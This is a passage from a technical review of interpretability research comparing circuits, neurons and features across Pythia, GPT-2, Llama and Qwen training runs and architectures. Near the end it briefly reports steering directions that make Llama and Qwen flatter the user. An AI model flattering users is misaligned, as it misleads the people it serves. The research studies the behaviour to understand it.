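The highest score in each model began to rise at around 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, in every run and at every size. A single curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variation. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and reached higher maximum scores. The position of the heads was less consistent. In Pythia-14M, for example, they formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others.

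This is good evidence that previous-token attention appears at a predictable time, but it provides little evidence about the rest of a circuit. The score measures only the best head in each model, so it doesn't show how many such heads there are. Trott also did not test what the heads contribute to the models' predictions.

A head that seems more specialised may partly be a previous-token head. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) looked for heads that attend from an ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning, such as from "lamb" to "marinated" in "marinated lamb". Ablating these heads in Pythia-14M made the model worse at distinguishing the meanings. But the heads were sensitive to the position of the clarifying word, which in the original sentences always came immediately before the ambiguous one. Rivière and Trott also repeated their analysis of how such heads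 develop, using the other Pythia-14M training runs.

### Abilities that depend on several heads

The timing is much less regular for abilities that need several heads to work together. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested all ten runs at each of the five sizes. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All ten runs learned it at 160M and at 410M, but some seeds of the smaller models never did. Runs also differed in when they first gave the right answer, though larger models did so earlier in training on average.

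The change was abrupt and coincided with the appearance of recognisable attention patterns, including those of previous-token and copying heads. To test whether these patterns caused the change, Baherwani and colleagues took the last checkpoint that failed and gave 16 of its heads the attention patterns those heads had in the next checkpoint. This recovered most of the improvement. The main analysis used one prompt per task, but they report that the findings also hold with several.

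A small model can therefore lack a circuit by chance in one training run. If Pythia-70M lacks an ability, researchers should try other seeds before concluding that a model of that size can't learn it.

### One task in ten runs

The most direct evidence on circuits comes from *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026). They studied IOI in all ten runs of Pythia-160M, using a test based on the heads' outputs. They patched the last-token outputs of a chosen set of heads from one sentence into another with a different answer. If the model then preferred the first sentence's answer, the set had carried that answer. They looked for the smallest set that succeeded on more than 90% of 1,000 sentence pairs.

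| Smallest set of heads that carries the answer | Number of runs |
|---|---|
| One head | 2 |
| Two heads | 4 |
| Three heads | 3 |
| Five heads (the smallest found) | 1 |

All ten runs were 91–99% accurate on the task. Part of the variation in the table comes from the cut-off, because a head that succeeds on 91% of pairs counts as sufficient and one that succeeds on 89% does not. But the underlying differences are also large. The best single head carried the answer on 99.4% of pairs in one run and 23.6% in another.

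The number of heads also changed within a run. In the run that He and colleagues followed most closely, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 on. Over the same period, the success rate of the best single head fell from a peak of 93% to 29%, and the smallest set changed size twelve times between successive checkpoints. Some of the difference between two finished models may therefore depend on when training stopped.

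These results show that a statement such as "Pythia-160M uses two heads to carry the answer" describes some training runs rather than the model's design. They don't show that the ten runs use different algorithms. One run could have a single strong name mover and another three weaker ones, yet both could follow the same steps. Checking this would require path patching in each run.

### Universal neurons

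Earlier work on separate runs compared individual neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* used five runs each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. For each neuron in one run, it found the neuron in another run whose activations correlated most closely with that neuron's activations over 100 million tokens. It then subtracted the best correlation found after randomly mixing the neurons in each layer. This baseline corrects for matches that don't depend on individual neurons. The stability score for heads has no such baseline.

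A neuron counted as universal if the remaining correlation averaged more than 0.5 across the other runs. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) met this threshold. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and about 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Universal neurons tended to be easier to interpret, and included neurons that respond to a particular letter or to medical text. Two runs can represent the same information in different combinations of neurons, so runs with few matching neurons may still have a lot in common.

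Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five runs of GPT-2 small through training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.7% at step 100,000 to 5.7% at step 300,000, and more than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The share depends heavily on the threshold for counting a neuron as universal. At step 300,000, it was 11.3% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.4% with 0.6.

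Nandan and colleagues also report that zeroing all the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while zeroing all the others had little effect. This is hard to believe as described, because the others make up about 95% of the neurons, and Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small could not do IOI without its later MLP blocks. Zeroing equal numbers of neurons from each group would be a better test.

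### How many runs does a claim about a design need?

One run is enough to show that a design can produce a certain circuit. Two runs can show that the circuit varies between runs, if the difference is larger than the noise from repeated extractions within each run. Claims about what a design usually or always produces require more than two runs.

If researchers examine n runs and find the same kind of head in all of them, they can be 95% confident that the share of all possible runs with that kind of head is at least 0.05^(1/n).

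| Runs examined, all with the head | Share of all runs that have it |
|---|---|
| 1 | At least 5% |
| 5 | At least 55% |
| 10 | At least 74% |
| 29 | At least 90% |
| 59 | At least 95% |

Five runs are therefore barely enough to support the claim that most runs have the head, and ten are ample. Claiming that nine in ten runs have it takes about 30. These figures assume that every run tested has the head and that the test makes no mistakes, so real studies would need more runs. Small samples can also miss unusual cases. A study that picked five of He and colleagues' ten runs at random would have had a 50% chance of leaving out the one where the smallest set had five heads.

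Estimating an average, such as the stability of a layer, usually takes fewer runs, but the choice of anchor matters. Bali and colleagues' plots for each configuration compare one anchor run with all the others. If that anchor is unusual, every comparison is affected, so 50 runs do not give 49 independent measurements. Repeating the calculation with each run as the anchor would solve this without further training.

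Ten training runs per size is a reasonable minimum for a claim about a model design, and the PolyPythias provide that many for sizes up to 410M parameters. Very few repeated runs are available above that size. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten runs of a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 design, but these were not public in 2025. Most circuits described in larger models come from a single training run, so nobody knows how typical those circuits are of the model's design.

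## Can two models be tested for a shared algorithm without interpreting either?

Most comparisons described so far required researchers to work out, at least roughly, what the parts of each model do. Sun and Toneva propose a test that skips this step. It is meant to show whether two models use the same algorithm on a task, a relation they call interpretive equivalence, even if nobody knows what the algorithm is. If Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B were equivalent in this sense on IOI, researchers would only have to interpret the smaller one.

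Sun and Toneva count two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They compare sets of networks because a single network can fit several explanations, as the tiny XOR networks did. The result still depends on the level of detail of the description, because all models that give the same answers are equivalent if each is described as a single step from prompt to answer.

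### The Congruity algorithm

Nobody can list every network that implements an explanation, so the Congruity algorithm creates a sample of them by modifying the two models, A and B:

1. In each model, find the components that don't affect the task. For IOI, these are the attention heads outside the circuit.
2. Change some of these components, for example by patching in their outputs from a sentence with the two names swapped. The changed model should still follow the same algorithm, so it counts as another version of the original. Make two versions of A and two of B.
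3. Measure how far apart the versions' activations are. The distance is the error that remains after fitting the best linear map from one set of activations to the other, in whichever direction is worse.
4. Give one point if the two versions of A are at least as close to each other as A is to B. Give another if the same holds for the two versions of B.
5. Repeat this for n rounds and calculate the score.

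score = 1 − |points / n − 1|

The table shows four rounds for two models that are hard to tell apart.

| Round | Distance between versions of A | Distance between versions of B | Distance from A to B | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |

The total is 4 points in 4 rounds, so the score is 1 − |1 − 1| = 1. If the distance from A to B were 2.0 every time, each round would give 2 points and the score would be 1 − |2 − 1| = 0.

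However, a score of 1 doesn't guarantee that the models are hard to tell apart. Suppose the versions of A are nearly identical, while any two versions of B are farther from each other than either is from A. Model A then gets its point in every round and B never does, so the total is still one point per round and the score is 1. Reporting the two models' points separately would reveal this.

### Tests on known algorithms and on IOI

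Sun and Toneva first tried Congruity on networks whose algorithms they knew. The networks had to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Sun and Toneva wrote six methods for this by hand. Four sort the list and then check it, for instance by testing whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates, which they call counting. For each method, they trained 100 transformers to keep its intermediate steps, using two to six layers and a wide range of widths. All 600 were at least 96% accurate, so they could not be told apart by accuracy alone.

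Networks that used the same method had high scores. The average was 0.43 among the sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

For IOI, the researchers made ten versions of each of several GPT-2 and Pythia models and compared their activations on 200 sentences. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, but only 0.13 between them. This agrees with Tigges and colleagues' finding of consistent circuits across Pythia sizes.

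The IOI result is weaker evidence than the first test, because every pair of models with supposedly different algorithms also came from different families. GPT-2 and Pythia have different training data and tokenisers, which could make their activations easy to tell apart on any task. A useful control would be to compare them on a task that both families solve in the same way. If the score were still about 0.13, it would reflect a difference between the families rather than between their algorithms.

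The low score is also surprising because both families use name movers and S-inhibition heads, and the clearest known difference between them is in how their copy suppression heads affect the answer. The sorting methods share only their first step, yet they scored much higher. Sun and Toneva also found unexpectedly high scores for two pairs, Pythia-160M with GPT-2 medium and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small, and could not explain them.

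### What does a score of 0.43 mean?

The score measures how often a model's own versions are closer to each other than to the other model. If this share is the same for both models and at least 50%, it equals 1 − score/2. A score of 0.43 therefore does not mean that two algorithms have 43% of their steps in common.

| Comparison | Average score | How often a model's own versions are closer |
|---|---|---|
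| Among sorting methods | 0.43 | 79% |
| Sorting and counting | 0.01 | 99.5% |
| IOI, within the two families | 0.73 and 0.92 | 64% and 54% |
| IOI, Pythia and GPT-2 | 0.13 | 94% |
| Two different tasks in GPT-2 | 0.48 | 76% |

The 0.43 is the average of a four-by-four block of comparisons, which appears to include each sorting method compared with itself. If those four self-comparisons scored about 1, the average between different sorting methods would be about 0.24.

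The last row comes from an experiment that compared predicting the next token of ordinary text with naming a word's part of speech. The two tasks scored 0.48 even though they seem to have little in common, probably because both used the same model. The score was higher when the next token was a closing bracket or sentence-ending punctuation, as Sun and Toneva had predicted, because predicting those tokens depends mainly on grammar.

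A score of 0.43 therefore has no fixed meaning across experiments. In the sorting experiment, it supports the claim that the sorting methods resemble one another more than they resemble the counting methods. The same score would not be enough to show that two language models share an algorithm.

### Mistakes that can change the score

Measuring congruity doesn't require interpreting the components, but it still requires a list of the ones that don't matter. Sun and Toneva point out that this list is easier to get than a minimal circuit, because researchers can test the components one at a time. But such tests can miss backup heads, and changing many of those at once could alter the algorithm.

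If the search labels too many heads as unimportant, the versions of a model become less alike, which can make a different model look similar. If it labels too few, the versions are almost identical and any other model looks different. If neither model has anything to change, even two training runs that follow exactly the same steps would score 0. Repeated extractions from one model often disagree, so researchers should check whether the score stays about the same with circuits from several extractions.

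The linear distance can also miss a shared algorithm. No linear map can turn the waves of a Clock network with frequency k = 3 into those of one with k = 5, so their activations would look unrelated. Changing the unimportant parts of the first network would never produce the second. Congruity would probably score the pair near 0, although the two networks are equivalent by the principle behind it.

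### The mathematical conditions

Sun and Toneva also prove two bounds that relate activations to explanations. Informally, they are

distance between explanations ≤ spread of A + spread of B + distance between activations + errors

distance between explanations ≥ (distance between activations − errors) / (L + 1)

The spread of an explanation is the largest distance between two networks that implement it, and L is the most that a change in a circuit can be magnified in the activations. The first bound is the sufficient condition: similar activations imply similar explanations, as long as the spreads are small. The second is the necessary condition: equivalent explanations imply similar activations. Both rest on assumptions, and the error terms measure how far some of these fall short:

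- A linear map can convert each layer's activations into the model's output, and the output back into the activations.
- The two models give similar outputs on the task.
- Small changes to a circuit cause only proportionally small changes in the activations.
- The activations are enough to recover the parts of the circuit that researchers compare.

These assumptions are demanding. An early layer's activations, for example, may not yet contain the answer. The first two assumptions also make the second bound uninformative. A lemma in the proof shows that, under them, the distance between activations can't exceed the error terms that the bound subtracts. The right-hand side is never above zero, so the bound holds for any two models that meet the assumptions, whatever their algorithms. The claim that a shared algorithm produces similar activations therefore depends on the experiments.

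*A rigorous metric for deciding when two neural networks are equivalent* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) compares weights instead, which avoids having to choose prompts. Its measure, tensor similarity, is designed for a class of networks called tensor-based models and ignores differences in weights that don't affect what the network computes.

### Stitching two models together

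Model stitching runs a prompt through the first layers of one model, converts the activations with a learned map, and feeds the result into the later layers of another. If the combined model works well, the first model's activations must contain information the second model's later layers can use.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) did this for pairs of models from the same family in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. Their map multiplies the first model's activations by a matrix and adds a constant vector, and they trained it to reproduce the second model's activations. The table shows the prediction error (loss) on web text.

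| First layers from | Later layers from | Loss when combined | Second model's own loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | Pythia-160M | 3.99 | 3.14 | 27% |
| Pythia-160M | Pythia-70M | 4.21 | 3.60 | 17% |
| GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | 3.08 | 2.77 | 11% |
| GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 small | 3.35 | 3.07 | 9% |
| Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B | 3.28 | 2.36 | 39% |
| Gemma-2 9B | Gemma-2 2B | 2.73 | 2.52 | 8% |

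Chen and colleagues see these losses as support for weak universality. But five of the six combinations predict text clearly worse than either of the original models. Because loss is logarithmic, the increase from 2.36 to 3.28 means the typical probability of the right token is about 2.5 times lower.

The map can also convert a single direction from one model to the other. The researchers used it to convert directions that make Gemma-2 2B respond in another language into directions for the 9B model. This worked well for some languages and poorly for others.

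In *NinaXander*, Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) stitched a version of Pythia-6.9B, a transformer, to RWKV-4-Raven-7B, a recurrent network that carries a fixed-size summary of earlier text instead of attending to each token. A linear map with a constant predicted about half of the variation in one model's activations from the other's (49% and 54% in the two directions), and a more flexible map did slightly better. When the researchers paired each token with a random one from the other model, the flexible map did worse than predicting the average activation, so the match depends on the text.

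A model with the first 5 layers of Pythia and the last 27 of RWKV answered science questions about as accurately as RWKV alone. However, no combination matched Pythia, and all did much worse on Wikipedia text, which the map had not been trained on. The conditions were also favourable, because the two models had the same tokeniser, number of layers and width, and had first been trained on the same collection of text.

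The stitch does little to show which layers correspond. Kotama and colleagues fitted a linear map between every pair of layers, and nearly all the maps fitted well. The average was 0.87 for layers at the same depth and 0.84 for the rest, where 1 is a perfect fit. These values are too high because the researchers fitted and tested the maps on the same data. Still, if almost any layer can be mapped to almost any other, a good fit is weak evidence that two models go through the same steps in the same order.

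More flexible maps seem to add only a little between models of the same family, too. *BridgeKV* (2026) passes stored keys and values from Llama-3.1 8B to Llama-3.2 1B. A linear map scored 64.4 on a measure of how closely answers match a reference text, and adding a non-linear correction raised the score to 67.0.

### A stitch that works for the wrong reason

Successful stitching doesn't show that two models use the same information. *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) demonstrates this with image-recognition networks. One network was trained to recognise handwritten digits in greyscale and another to recognise ten plain background colours. The researchers then trained a stitch to convert each colour into a particular digit. Although the coloured images contained no digits, the combined network was 100% accurate, compared with 99% for the digit network on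 its own task.

Smith and colleagues also replaced the first network with ten clusters of random noise, and the stitch worked again. This is probably because the later layers of a digit classifier need only ten distinguishable groups of activations, so the stitch can learn which group to send where.

The language-model stitches are less prone to this problem because they were trained to match the second model's activations at every token, not just to produce the right answers. However, *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that matching outputs is too forgiving and that matching activations directly can be too strict, since it also penalises differences that later layers ignore. It proposes training the stitch so that the second model's later layers behave as they normally would.

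### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary of features for two models. It reads both models' activations on the same text and calculates a single activation fⱼ for each feature j. Each model has its own direction dⱼ for that feature:

activation of model A ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ(A)

activation of model B ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ(B)

If a feature's direction has a length of 2 in both model A and model B, the feature is shared. If the length is 2 in A and 0 in B, the feature appears to exist only in A.

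The training method can invent such differences. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared Gemma-2 2B with its chat version. The original kind of crosscoder keeps activations sparse with an L1 penalty, which adds up

fⱼ × (length of dⱼ(A) + length of dⱼ(B))

over all features. One problem is that the penalty can shrink a direction to zero in the model where the feature matters less, even though the feature is still present there. Another is that the penalty has no preference for shared features. Suppose both models represent a concept with an activation of 1 and a direction of length 1. One shared feature costs 1 × (1 + 1) = 2, and two separate features, one for each model, also cost 1 + 1 = 2. The crosscoder can therefore list a shared concept as two exclusive ones.

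Minder and colleagues checked 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model by measuring how well each one explained the base model's activations. Most were not specific to the chat model. They then trained a BatchTopK crosscoder, which drops the sparsity penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features across each batch of text. Splitting a concept into two features now uses up two of that fixed number, and most of the features this crosscoder found only in the chat model passed the check.

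They also tested whether these features affect behaviour by adding them to the base model's activations, running the result through the chat model's later layers, and measuring how close the output came to the chat model's. Of the 3,176 features that the BatchTopK crosscoder rated most specific to chat, the top half closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's output near the start of a response, and the bottom half closed 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, the same rating did not identify the features that mattered. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses BatchTopK for this reason.

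### Crosscoders across architectures

A chat model starts out as a copy of its base model, which makes the two easy to compare. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, were the first to train crosscoders on models with different architectures. They compared Llama-3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model based on Qwen3-8B. Because the tokenisers differ, they first matched stretches of text that covered the same words.

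Jiralerspong and Bricken were concerned about the opposite error, missing real differences. A feature that helps to reconstruct both models reduces the training error more than one that helps with only one of them, so crosscoders tend to learn shared features first. They therefore reserved part of the dictionary for each model. On artificial data with known concepts, this design found more of the concepts exclusive to one model but usually also produced more false positives. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) instead reserves a set of features for what the two models have in common.

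The features exclusive to Qwen included one for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and those exclusive to Llama included one for American exceptionalism. Amplifying each feature changed its model's answers in the expected direction. To check that the features were exclusive, the researchers used a stitch, trained separately from the crosscoder, to convert each feature into the other model's activation space. They then amplified the feature in both models and had a language model rate how similar the effects were. Features from the reserved parts were more likely than an ordinary crosscoder's exclusive features to have a completely different effect in the other model.

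This is good evidence for particular differences, but it doesn't measure how much two models differ overall, because Jiralerspong and Bricken set the share of exclusive features in advance, at 5% in the main Llama–Qwen comparison. A conversion could also fail because the stitch was poor.

The researchers also found a direction that makes Llama flatter the user, and used the crosscoder's shared features to translate it for Qwen, which then flattered the user in much the same way. The two models can therefore respond alike to corresponding directions in their middle layers. To find out whether they also compute flattery in the same way, researchers would have to trace which components write to and read from that direction in each model.
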